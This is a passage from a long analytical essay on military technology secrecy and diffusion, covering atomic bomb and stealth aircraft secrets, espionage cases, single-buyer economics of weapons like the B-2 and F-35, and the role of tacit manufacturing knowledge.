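The compartments could be dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing material in ways that could have set off a chain reaction, because nobody had told them about the danger. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, insisted that scientists there discuss the whole problem with one another. The compartments were therefore weakest at the laboratory that designed the bomb, where Fuchs was spying for the Soviet Union.

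In one case, secrecy itself revealed the project. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist in military service, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it.

Six days after Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the Manhattan Project's science that also set out what its scientists could discuss in public. The report left out implosion, the method used to compress the plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb, but Klaus Fuchs had already passed that to the Soviet Union.

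The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy automatic. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing their nuclear fuel, unless the Atomic Energy Commission had released it, whereas most government information is secret only if an official decides that it is. Lawyers call such nuclear information "born secret" because the rule can apply even to an idea that a private citizen works out alone.

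In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb based on an equivalent principle in 1955, about 24 years before the American public learned the idea. The fact that a secret hasn't appeared in the press is therefore poor evidence that a foreign government doesn't know it.

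### How the Pentagon hid stealth

Stealth began with much less secrecy. The earlier research on radar scattering and computer flight control was unclassified, and the programme itself started at Confidential, the lowest classification level. The trade press had reported on it before the Pentagon made it a special access program in 1976. *Aviation Week* wrote in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying three firms to work on an aircraft that could escape radar, infrared and visual tracking (Mahnken 2020, *Selective Disclosure*). Later articles disclosed Lockheed's contract and the first test flights, but gave few details.

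The government acknowledged stealth on 22 August 1980, when the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". His announcement shocked the programme's managers. President Carter was running for re-election and facing criticism for cancelling the B-1 bomber, and stealth gave him a good answer. The F-117 would also soon need a budget too large to hide easily.

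Brown did not mention any particular aircraft. The F-117 became operational in October 1983 at a new $200 million base in the Nevada desert, and the United States did not tell even Britain about the aircraft until late 1985. Yet in May 1983, *Stealth Technology* (Middleton, 1983) had already described plans for 110 stealth bombers and mentioned reports of a stealth fighter. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of the "F-19 Stealth Fighter", but it looked little like the F-117.

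The Pentagon disclosed the F-117 on 10 November 1988, two days after a presidential election. It displayed the first B-2 twelve days later. The Air Force had already released a drawing of the B-2 that confirmed it was a flying wing, but Time (1988) reported that the artist had masked details such as the engine exhausts. The bomber's range, speed and cruising altitude were still secret. Northrop's Tacit Blue, which never went into production, stayed secret until 1996, more than a decade after its last flight.

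### What the Soviet Union knew

Soviet analysts learned much of what they knew about stealth by reading American magazines. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* describes a 1988 CIA memo on Soviet writing about the subject. Bill Sweetman, a British aviation journalist, accounted for 40 per cent of its references to Western press reports. The CIA concluded that the Soviets probably had a good understanding of the American programmes.

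The Soviets also had spies. In 1981 the FBI discovered that an engineer at Hughes, an electronics company, had sold the Soviet Union information about the B-2's radar, which was meant to be hard for an enemy to detect. In 1984 it arrested a Northrop engineer for trying to sell other secrets about the bomber.

None of this produced a Soviet stealth aircraft. In *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984), the CIA was certain that the Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s, although its published theory was as good as American theory. Soviet engineers had used radar-absorbing materials for twenty years, with modest success. The CIA thought they would probably cut the forward cross-section of some existing aircraft tenfold during the 1980s, mainly by adding such materials. By the fourth-root rule, that would reduce the distance at which radar could detect them by only 44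 per cent.

The CIA also thought that Soviet research had probably intensified in the early 1980s because the United States was so obviously interested in stealth. If so, the Soviets knew about the American project for at least five years before making a serious effort of their own, which followed Brown's announcement. News that stealth worked may have mattered more than news that Americans were studying it. This is only an inference from timing, and the agency was partly guessing about the Soviet programme. In 1988 it warned that the Soviets might already have a prototype, but the first Russian stealth fighter did not fly until 2010.

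### The Soviet theory behind American stealth

Some of the physics that American designers used was Soviet and had never been secret. When a radar wave hits metal, it drives electric currents across the surface, and those currents produce the echo. Physical optics, the usual method for calculating an echo, assumed that the current at each point was the same as it would be on an endless smooth surface. This assumption works well in the middle of a large panel but badly near an edge.

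Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to calculate the extra currents near edges. He set out the theory in a book that anyone could buy, *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962). On an ordinary aircraft, the large surfaces return so much energy that the edges hardly matter. Once a stealth designer has tilted those surfaces away from the radar, the edges produce much of the remaining echo, so the designer needs to calculate their contribution accurately.

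The US Air Force translated Ufimtsev's book in 1971 under a programme for translating Soviet technical literature, and approved the translation for public release. Westwick writes that the American teams, especially Northrop's, recognized the book as a major breakthrough. The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth*, which draws on the memoirs of Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's Skunk Works, describes it as similarly important to Lockheed's work. Ufimtsev had also been reading unclassified American research.

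The Soviet Union therefore had the theory first and knew by 1975 that Americans were trying to build a stealth aircraft. Secrecy about the project or its basic physics can't explain why the Soviets took so long to build one. Secrecy might have protected other things, such as coating recipes. The CIA noted that much of the progress in radar-absorbing materials came from trial and error, so a rival that couldn't obtain a recipe would have had to repeat many of the failures.

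### What secrecy cost and what it bought

Security added perhaps 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2, according to Westwick. Mahnken's estimate of 10 to 15 per cent relies on Westwick's earlier book, so it isn't independent. The Air Force originally priced 132 bombers at $36.6 billion. If that price included a 15 per cent addition for security, security accounted for about $4.8 billion of it. Investigating one employee for a high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months, during which the firm paid the employee but could not use them on the project.

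Classification also separated the B-2's designers from the people building it. This probably did more harm than the paperwork, because Westwick attributes much of both firms' success with stealth to close contact between designers and the shop floor. With that contact, a machinist could tell a designer early on that a part was impossible to make.

Congress had little control over the spending. The Pentagon briefed a few members of the defence committees, who then had to persuade their colleagues to approve money for something they could not describe. When a proposed amendment would have forced the Air Force to publish the B-2's total cost, General Lawrence Skantze told Air & Space Forces Magazine that keeping even the dollar values secret benefited national security. The Air Force released an overall figure in June 1986, and two years later Time reported that the cost could double. It's hard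 to know how much Congress could have done to limit the cost, since large weapons programmes often exceed their budgets even when their spending is public.

Supporters of secrecy say it speeds up development. The F-117 had few auditors and flew within three years of its contract, but the B-2 was also secret and took almost eight. The B-2 was a larger and more difficult aircraft, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it suggests that secrecy mainly helps a small team that would have worked quickly anyway.

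Secrecy also left Soviet analysts unsure how well stealth worked. Press reports mixed fact with fantasy, and the CIA did not entirely object. In March 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) relayed an Aviation Week report that the Pentagon and the CIA were spreading false information about 15 to 20 programmes, including the stealth fighter and bomber. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section varied so widely that a Soviet planner who believed the highest would have thought existing radars nearly adequate, while one who believed the lowest might have given up on radar.

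Secrecy can also hurt the armed forces that keep it. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, so secretly that its soldiers had little chance to work out how to use it. According to Mahnken, the gun had very little effect on the war with Prussia that followed.

### Why a state may reveal a weapon

A weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, said "there's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a program whose existence is secret. Revealing a weapon can also make a rival spend money on defending against it, and a state may prefer its rival to buy radars rather than missiles. Mahnken calls revealing weapons deliberately for such purposes *selective disclosure*.

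Whether to reveal a weapon depends largely on how easily a rival can counter it. If a jammer works only because an enemy radar has a fault that engineers could fix in a week, the state should keep the jammer secret until a war. Stealth was a better candidate for disclosure, because countering it meant replacing much of a national air defence network. In 1985 American intelligence estimated that Soviet defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. The United States also had a spy, Adolf Tolkachev, inside a Soviet radar design bureau from 1977 to 1985, so it could judge how quickly the Soviets were responding.

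Mahnken reports that the Soviet Union raised its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 entered service, a rate that doubles spending in nine years. But the F-117 was officially secret for its first five years in service, and Soviet planners also had to prepare for B-1 bombers and cruise missiles, so we can't attribute the whole increase to stealth. Domestic politics explains the timing of the American announcements at least as well as strategy does.

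Some disclosures are false. In the early 1980s the Pentagon tested an interceptor designed to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. The testers planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think the interceptor had hit it. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, in 1984, the testers dropped the planned explosion but made the target easier for the interceptor's sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it. The Pentagon later abandoned the deception, partly because discovery would have damaged the reputation for advanced technology that the deception was meant to enhance.

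### The theft of F-35 data

In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics. Lockheed, the aircraft's manufacturer, said it knew of no loss of classified information. In June 2013 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told senators he was reasonably confident that classified information about the F-35 was safe, but not at all confident about the unclassified information, much of which he said was being stolen.

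Unclassified data can still be valuable. A fighter has many parts, and drawings or test results that reveal little separately could together save a rival a lot of work. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers in China steal data on military aircraft. In 2017 Australian officials disclosed that a hacker had taken about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from a small contractor. They described the data as commercially sensitive but unclassified.

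It is unclear how much the thefts could have helped China's first stealth fighter, the J-20. It first flew in January 2011, and its designers must have settled its basic shape well before that. The Journal reported that the F-35 intrusions went back at least to 2007, so some of the data might have arrived early enough to influence the design. It is more plausible that the thefts helped the smaller J-35, which came later and resembles the F-35 more closely.

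The Gillis' 2019 Washington Post article, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?*, cites reports that China stole over 50 terabytes of data on American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines in about 15 years. The Gillis argue that stolen data helps most when a country is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left to solve. China was much closer to building a stealth fighter in 2009 than the Soviet Union had been in 1975, so a theft of the same size could have been worth more to it. Kendall's testimony described what thieves had taken but did not estimate how many years China had saved.

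### The dispute over the W88

In 1995 a Chinese man gave the CIA a Chinese government document that contained secret information about the W88, the American warhead for the Trident II missile. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had directed him. Why China would reveal that it had the information is still unclear.

Two official reports in 1999 agreed that China had obtained American nuclear secrets but differed about how much they had helped. A House committee led by Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on the W88 and several other warheads, and that this put its knowledge of thermonuclear weapons "on a par with our own". The intelligence agencies' more cautious damage assessment found that China had obtained at least basic design information on several modern warheads by espionage, and that this had probably accelerated its work. But the agencies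 did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

The agencies also could not tell how much of China's progress came from spying and how much came from published research, scientific contacts and its own work. They saw no sign that the stolen information had yet led China to deploy a new nuclear weapon. Their assessment seems more reliable than the Cox committee's, because the committee's claim of parity assumed that having information about a design is much the same as being able to build it.

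Investigators never publicly established who passed on the W88 information. They concentrated on Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors did not charge him with giving it to China. After nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling secret information, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him. Documents with similar details had gone to hundreds of addresses in the government and its contractors, so the leak could have come from almost any of them.

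### Which secret lasted longest

| Secret | Atomic bomb | Stealth aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The project exists | Moscow had word of it by 1942 | Aviation Week reported it in June 1975 |
| The weapon is possible | Hiroshima proved it in August 1945 | The Pentagon announced it in August 1980 |
| How it works | Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb by mid-1945 | The basic theory was public from 1962, but many details of the coatings remain secret |
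| How well it performs | Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed its effects in August 1945 | Exact radar cross-sections remain secret |

Performance has been the most durable secret in stealth. The B-2 first flew in 1989, and 37 years later its radar cross-section is still classified. Details of the coatings have also stayed secret, though less securely, because wreckage can reveal them. Serbia reportedly passed pieces of an F-117 to Russia after shooting it down in 1999. Even an aircraft's existence can stay secret for many years, as Tacit Blue's did, but Tacit Blue was experimental and never had to enter service.

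The atomic bomb is different because using it showed roughly how powerful it was. Later warheads were easier to keep secret because nobody has used one in war, and even the weight of the W76 is uncertain in public sources. Navies also still classify their measurements of submarine noise. But a foreign navy may have made its own recordings, and a foreign air force may have tracked a B-2 without announcing it.

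Keeping a weapon's performance secret mainly protects its advantage in use, because a rival that doesn't know the B-2's radar cross-section can't be sure how sensitive its radars need to be. Secrecy about performance does much less to prevent the rival from building its own stealth bomber.

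## How a single government buyer slows the spread of a technology

A company that makes a pump for airliners can sell it to airlines and repair shops worldwide. A competitor can buy one, take it apart, hire the engineers who designed it or approach the firm that supplied the metal. The only lawful customer for a radar-absorbing coating made for the B-2 is the American government. If having a single government buyer protects a lead, it does so by closing these commercial routes, leaving a rival with spying, published research and its own work.

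### Closing the commercial routes

Stealth has no civilian version. An airline wants air traffic controllers to see its aircraft, so it would not pay for a shape or a coating that hides them. Even where civilians might want a military product, the armed forces often demand such high performance that nobody else can afford it, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017).

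The government that buys a weapon also decides who else may have it. In the United States the executive branch proposes arms sales case by case, and Congress reviews them. Robert Farley argued in The Diplomat that legitimate cooperation in building weapons may spread technology better than the computer espionage that worries Western analysts. If he is right, control over sales and joint production closes a more useful route than espionage.

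A single buyer also tends to have few suppliers. Defence contractors must follow special accounting and disclosure rules that are expensive to learn, so new firms seldom enter, and firms that have mastered the rules have a reason to stay. As a result, fewer people learn the technical methods, and those who do have few other employers who could use their skills.

Staff can still move between military and civilian work when the government is a technology's only buyer. Lockheed was building an airliner, the L-1011, while it developed stealth, and Westwick writes that several of its key stealth engineers came from the unclassified side of the company. They could have gone back and used their general skills there, but what they had learned about scattering radar waves was no use in designing an airliner.

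### What the B-2 cost per aircraft

A single buyer also limits how many copies a manufacturer can sell. That matters because someone has to pay for the development of a weapon however many are built:

$$\text{unit cost} = \text{production cost per aircraft} + \frac{\text{development cost}}{\text{number built}}$$

In GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1997), Congress's auditors reported $24,696 million for development and $19,504 million for procurement, for a fleet of 21 aircraft. In millions of dollars:

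$$\frac{19{,}504}{21} + \frac{24{,}696}{21} \approx 929 + 1{,}176 = 2{,}105$$

Military construction added $26 million per aircraft, for a total of $2,131 million. The division between production and development is rough, because six of the 21 were upgraded test aircraft. The figures also combine dollars from different years without adjusting for inflation.

The government cut the planned B-2 fleet from 132 bombers to 75 in 1990 and to 20 in 1992, then added one more in 1996. The table divides the same development cost by different fleet sizes to give a cost per aircraft.

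| Aircraft built | Development cost per aircraft |
|---|---|
| 132 (original plan) | $187 million |
| 75 (1990 plan) | $329 million |
| 21 (actual fleet) | $1,176 million |
| 10 (hypothetical follower) | $2,470 million |

Once the United States had already paid to develop the B-2, an extra bomber would have cost it roughly the production cost. A country starting from nothing would have to pay for development first. Stolen or published research might reduce that expense, but even if it were halved, development would still add more than $1.2 billion to the cost of each aircraft in a fleet of ten.

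A large order, even from a single government, solves much of this problem by spreading the development cost over more aircraft. Nobody outside China knows what the J-20 cost to develop. But if it cost as much as the B-2 did, that would be only about $50 million to $60 million per aircraft for a fleet of 400 to 500. The same development cost spread over Russia's 20 or so Su-57s would be over $1.2 billion each.

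### Who can adopt an innovation

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that an armed force needs both the money to buy or build a major innovation and an organization able to change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. He calls this adoption capacity theory. High unit costs and the lack of a commercial base raise the financial requirement. The organizational requirement is higher when the innovation changes what a service thinks its main job is or threatens the status of its leading officers.

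Aircraft carriers required a lot of both. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz writes that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but at first used its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

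Stealth fighters are expensive, but they probably disrupt an air force less, because pilots of ordinary fighters can fly them. The theory would therefore predict that rich countries with established air forces adopt them first, and China fits this fairly well.

Operating the B-2 still took a considerable organization. In the year to March 1997, each hour of flight required an average of 124 hours of maintenance at the bomber's main base. Repairs to the stealth materials needed a shelter with controlled temperature and humidity. GAO found that B-2s were ready for at least part of their mission 66 per cent of the time when stealth was left out of the assessment, but only 26 per cent when it was included. A country that bought such an aircraft without building up the maintenance crews would soon lose the benefit of its stealth.

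The organizational half of the theory is harder to test. Horowitz applied it to terrorist groups that adopted suicide bombing and used a group's age to measure its flexibility. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, argued that size would have been a better measure. Without an agreed measure, researchers may call an organization inflexible only after it has failed to adopt something.

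### The F-22 ban and the F-35's many customers

Since 1998 Congress has barred the government from spending appropriated money to approve or license the sale of the F-22 to any foreign government. The ban is called the Obey amendment, after the congressman David Obey. Australia, Japan and Israel expressed interest in the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The House of Representatives proposed repealing the ban in its defence spending bill for 2007, but opponents blocked the repeal in negotiations with the Senate.

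The Congressional Research Service's *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan* (2009) sets out the arguments over a sale. Japan would probably have wanted to build the aircraft under licence, which would have taught its engineers about the design. The Pentagon would presumably have preferred to sell a less capable version and keep production in the United States. Japan had no record of passing on imported technology, but in 2002 its military personnel leaked secret data about Aegis, an American naval weapon system.

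By 2009 the F-22's design, as well as the law, stood in the way of exporting it. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, said that the F-22, unlike the F-35, "was not designed from the outset to be exported", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*. The government had designed the aircraft for one customer, so making a version that was safe to sell to others would have been very expensive. Senator Daniel Inouye told Defense Daily that he supported sales to countries such as Japan but did not plan to call for an end to the export ban that year.

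The F-35 had foreign customers from the beginning. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024) reports that by December 2024, 19 governments had agreed to buy it and seven allies were sharing the cost of development. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Lightning II Fast Facts* (2026) lists more than 1,355 deliveries by late August 2026, about seven times the F-22 fleet.

The Pentagon estimated the price of one F-35 at $62 million to $77 million, taking the benefit of foreign sales into account. That range evidently leaves out much of the cost, because the Pentagon also estimated that developing and building its own 2,470 aircraft would cost $485.2 billion, or $196 million each. Foreign orders still help by spreading fixed costs over more aircraft and keeping the factory busy.

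Wider sales also gave outsiders more chances to learn about the F-35, as the theft of data from an Australian contractor showed. Turkey helped pay for the F-35's development, but the United States removed it from the programme in 2019 after it bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. An S-400 radar that regularly tracked friendly F-35s could collect data Russia would want. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* reports that Turkey was seeking 40 F-35s in 2026, and that President Trump said in July he would consider the sale.

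These policies had no clear effect on China's progress. The gap between the F-35 and China's J-35 was almost the same as the gap between the F-22 and China's J-20, although the United States sold the F-35 to allies and did not sell them the F-22. The comparison is limited because Chinese engineers had already built the J-20 when they finished the J-35, and because the United States controlled both markets, choosing every foreign buyer of the F-35.

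### Naval reactors and two shipyards

Naval nuclear propulsion comes closest to a pure monopsony. The US Navy is the only American customer for submarine reactors, and a single government office, Naval Reactors, oversees them from design to disposal. Two shipyards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, build the submarines. Apart from Russia's icebreakers, nuclear-powered civilian ships never found a lasting market.

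Even submarine technology isn't completely separate from civilian industry. American engineers developed the pressurized-water reactor for submarines, and it then became the most common type in civilian power stations. The best-known leak of submarine technology, the Toshiba-Kongsberg sales, also involved civilian machine tools.

Only six navies have put nuclear-powered submarines into service in more than seventy years. American permission made a large difference for two allies. The United States agreed in 1958 to sell Britain the reactor used in its first nuclear submarine, which entered service in 1963, and agreed in 2021 to help Australia acquire nuclear submarines.

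Having a single government buyer did little to delay the Soviet Union, the rival that most concerned the United States. The Soviets had a nuclear submarine at sea in 1958, only four years after USS Nautilus joined the American fleet. The number of shipyards doesn't explain the lead in quieting either. The lead was wide in the 1960s, when several American yards, including Mare Island, built nuclear submarines, and it narrowed just after the number had fallen to two by the late 1970s.

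### Three difficulties

A single buyer can end a line of development by itself. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, put off a new bomber "until we have a better understanding of the need, the requirement, and the technology", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force B-21 Raider Long-Range Strike Bomber* (2019). No other customer could keep the project going, and the B-21 first flew 34 years after the B-2. Horowitz also blames bureaucratic resistance for the military's failure to fund the X-47B, an autonomous drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers. When orders stop, the government may have to pay to keep suppliers in business. In the mid-1990s Congress gave the B-2 programme $125 million to preserve its industrial base.

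The Soviet government was also the only domestic buyer of Soviet weapons, but its air defence missiles still reached North Vietnam and Arab states because Moscow chose to send them. The spread of a finished weapon therefore depends on whether the government allows exports. A single buyer can also hold back its own country. Westwick points out that the Soviet Union lacked the flourishing high-tech industry that China has today, so Soviet weapons designers had much less civilian technology to borrow.

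In the most direct statistical test, Schmid found no sign that military technology spreads more slowly than civilian technology. He studied about 17,700 inventions patented from 2006 to 2010 by 35 organizations that supply armed forces, and measured how far each one spread by counting the later patents that cited it. After he adjusted for other differences, military patents received about 3 per cent fewer citations than civilian ones, which could easily have been chance. Patents owned by government agencies were cited no less often than those owned by firms. Schmid suggests that military research may produce unusually versatile technologies, which would offset the barriers to their spread.

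His result counts against the claim that military technology in general spreads slowly, but it is weaker evidence about stealth. Patents are public, and the government can keep the most sensitive inventions out of them. A citation also shows only that a later inventor referred to an idea, which is much easier than putting a weapon into service. VoxEU describes another kind of spread. When American defence spending raised government-funded research in the chemical industry, private research in the German chemical industry appeared to rise too. But chemicals have many civilian buyers, so the finding doesn't show what happens when a technology has none.

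### Separating monopsony from cost

Most of the rare technologies with a single government buyer were also very expensive, so expense alone might explain their rarity. Technologies that had a single government buyer or were very expensive, but not both, are more informative.

| | Only governments buy | Civilians buy too |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper to develop** | Cruise missiles: many countries have them | Small drones: many countries make them |
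| **Very costly to develop** | Stealth bombers: only the United States has fielded one | Large airliners: few firms make them, but airlines everywhere own them |

These examples suggest that cost matters more than government control in determining who can make a technology, but less in determining who can own one. Japan could probably have afforded some F-22s in 2009, but American law kept it from buying any. China did not need permission to build its own stealth fighter, so cost and difficulty were the more important barriers. But four hand-picked examples are a weak test, and the two causes overlap, because an export ban raises unit cost by keeping orders small.

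A better test would compare many military and civilian products with similar development costs and count the years until a second country made each one. If having a single buyer slows the spread of a technology independently of cost, the military products should take longer. Researchers could also check whether foreign manufacturers caught up faster after a technology gained a civilian market while its development cost stayed about the same. Employment and supplier records could help show whether fewer engineers and parts reach foreign competitors from single-buyer industries than from equally expensive commercial ones, as the theory predicts.

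## Specialized factories and knowledge that cannot be written down

A rival that can pay for a weapon still has to learn how to make it. Spies can copy the part of that knowledge that is in documents, but the rest is tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) argued that even nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, although much of the physics behind them is public.

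### What bomb designers know

Several physicists on the Manhattan Project expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner thought the only real difficulty was producing the plutonium, so he advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but within three years Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Robert Serber's lectures to the first recruits in April 1943 already contained the basic idea of the bomb, so most of the new people were there to solve engineering problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill turned out to be as important as nuclear physics.

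For the later Cold War, they interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. By then designers had some of the world's fastest computers and simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines. The programs still relied on approximations, and designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25 per cent of it. Designers had to judge which parts of a program to trust. One tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic".

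New nuclear weapon designers took about five years to become useful, and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee put the total number of designers at about eighty around 1976, the peak, and about fifty in the late 1980s. Factories also depended on designers to decide whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 requests a month for such decisions on each type of weapon.

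The claim that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" depends on skills like these. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that after about two generations without anyone designing or building the weapons, nobody would be left to teach the craft. The drawings would survive, but a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent part of what its designers used to know.

They qualified the claim. People would still know that the weapons were possible and roughly how hard they had been to build. Civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work would keep related skills alive, and a crude bomb might need much less judgement than a modern one. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. If that is right, losing the designers would be only one part of dismantling it.

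The designers also had reason to emphasize their own judgement, since some were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing. Most had worked on compact weapons in which small errors could ruin the result. One source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that much of the physics of larger and simpler weapons is "quite forgiving". The interviews are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to match an advanced American warhead than of how hard it is to build a first bomb.

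### Programmes that began with someone else's design

Livermore opened in 1952 with access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but few of its staff had designed a nuclear weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed, and the first left the tower that held the device standing. Its first successful test came in March 1955. But Livermore had chosen to try new designs instead of copying old ones, so its failures don't show that copying was impossible.

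The Soviet project tried to copy the American bomb using a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs. When Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that the stolen information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his staff still had to repeat the calculations and tests. Factory methods caused more trouble than nuclear physics, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of them.

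British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, compiled a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components but often did not know how to manufacture them. In 1944 British planners expected an atomic research centre with fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people apart from industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

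If documents were enough to build an atomic bomb, later programmes should have been much faster than the first, but they were slower. The United States took about three years, the Soviet Union four, Britain nearly six, France five and China about nine. Producing plutonium or enriched uranium took up much of that time, and most of these countries had less money than the United States, so the figures don't isolate the effect of missing skill. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, each country also seems to have succeeded in its first test, which is evidence that outsiders can master the craft without a teacher.

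Dennis concludes from the same history that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. According to press reports he cites, China gave Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He judges that this did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build one.

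Some knowledge is missing from documents only because nobody thought to write it down. Iranian engineers had plenty of information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but theirs kept destroying themselves. They eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that unbalanced the machines. Physics Today presents this as a lesson in tacit knowledge and estimates that Iran lost some centrifuges and probably weeks of work. But anyone can write "wear gloves" in a manual. A spy could have brought home that instruction and saved Iran the trouble, but not the judgement that the American designer failed to put into his textbook.

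Tacit knowledge can also become part of a machine. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Later, laboratories bought a machine instead. The milling machines that Toshiba sold to the Soviet Union did something similar for submarine propellers. A rival that can buy the right equipment may need less skill than the leader did.

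### Stealth on the factory floor

A stealth aircraft needs a surface so smooth that ordinary workmanship can spoil it. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, reports that three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface could compromise an aircraft's stealth. An instruction to tighten every screw is easy to write, but workers have to follow it on every panel of every aircraft, and inspectors have to catch any screws they miss. Lockheed's F-117 programme manager described the work as a tightrope walk between "extreme care and Swiss-watch perfection".

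Stealth coatings were also difficult to work with because they changed with temperature and humidity. A team could follow the same recipe on different days and get different results unless it controlled the building's climate or knew how to compensate. The B-2 needed climate-controlled repair shelters for the same reason. A rival that stole the recipe would still have had to learn how the coating behaved in its own factory.

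Kelly Johnson, who led the design of Lockheed's SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, reportedly said that the Soviet Union could not have built it even from the blueprints. Nobody tested his claim, but it is plausible. Flying at three times the speed of sound heated the aircraft's body to more than 600°F, so Lockheed had to develop special fuel, sealants, paints, wiring and manufacturing tools. Soviet engineers with the drawings would have known the shape of each part but would still have needed the tools and materials to make it. Getting those might have taken years, though not necessarily as long as Lockheed's own work, because the engineers would have known from the start that the design flew.

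Johnson's experience was less help with stealth. He believed that the aircraft that became the F-117 would never fly because its aerodynamics were so bad. The Gillis note that he would have been right without computerized flight control, which engineers had spent more than twenty years developing. Long practice can therefore mislead people when the technology changes, which gives a latecomer an opening.

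### When the leader loses the skill

Fogbank is the code name for a material in some American nuclear warheads. Workers produced it in the 1980s. The government later needed more to refurbish old warheads, but the first attempts to make it again failed. According to the Gillis, recovering the process took ten years and cost more than $90 million. They blame the Navy, whose submarines carry the warheads, but the work was the responsibility of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the civilian agency that maintains American warheads.

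The Government Accountability Office found that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. It warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". Better records would have preserved some of this knowledge. But Los Alamos later concluded that the original producers had not known everything that made their process work, so even perfect records of what they knew would have been incomplete.

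Britain had a similar experience with its Astute-class attack submarines. It designed its previous class in the 1980s, then let the workforce at its only submarine shipyard shrink severely before ordering the first three Astutes in 1997. By 2009 the programme was nearly five years late and more than £1 billion over budget. The builder brought in experienced engineers from Electric Boat, the American submarine yard, and HMS Astute joined the Royal Navy in 2010.

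Astute's problems had other causes besides lost skill. The yard was using unfamiliar design software, and the government had given the contractor more responsibility than before while cutting its own technical staff. But hiring people who were still building submarines was a sensible remedy for missing experience. Britain could do it only because a close ally was willing to help, and a hostile state would have had to learn more slowly.

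Both countries recovered what they had lost, but relearning it was slow and expensive. Their experience also shows that if the leader stops building, its lead can shrink even when the rival makes no progress. The Gillis cite an estimate that shipyard workers need six to eight years to reach 90 per cent of their best productivity. A yard that lets experienced workers go can't replace them quickly when the next order arrives.

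### Why complexity might make copying harder

The Gillis build a general theory from evidence of this kind. They argue that a latecomer benefits from copying only if it can easily acquire the industry needed to use the leader's designs and easily obtain the leader's know-how. They think both conditions held fairly well around 1900 and have since become much harder to meet.

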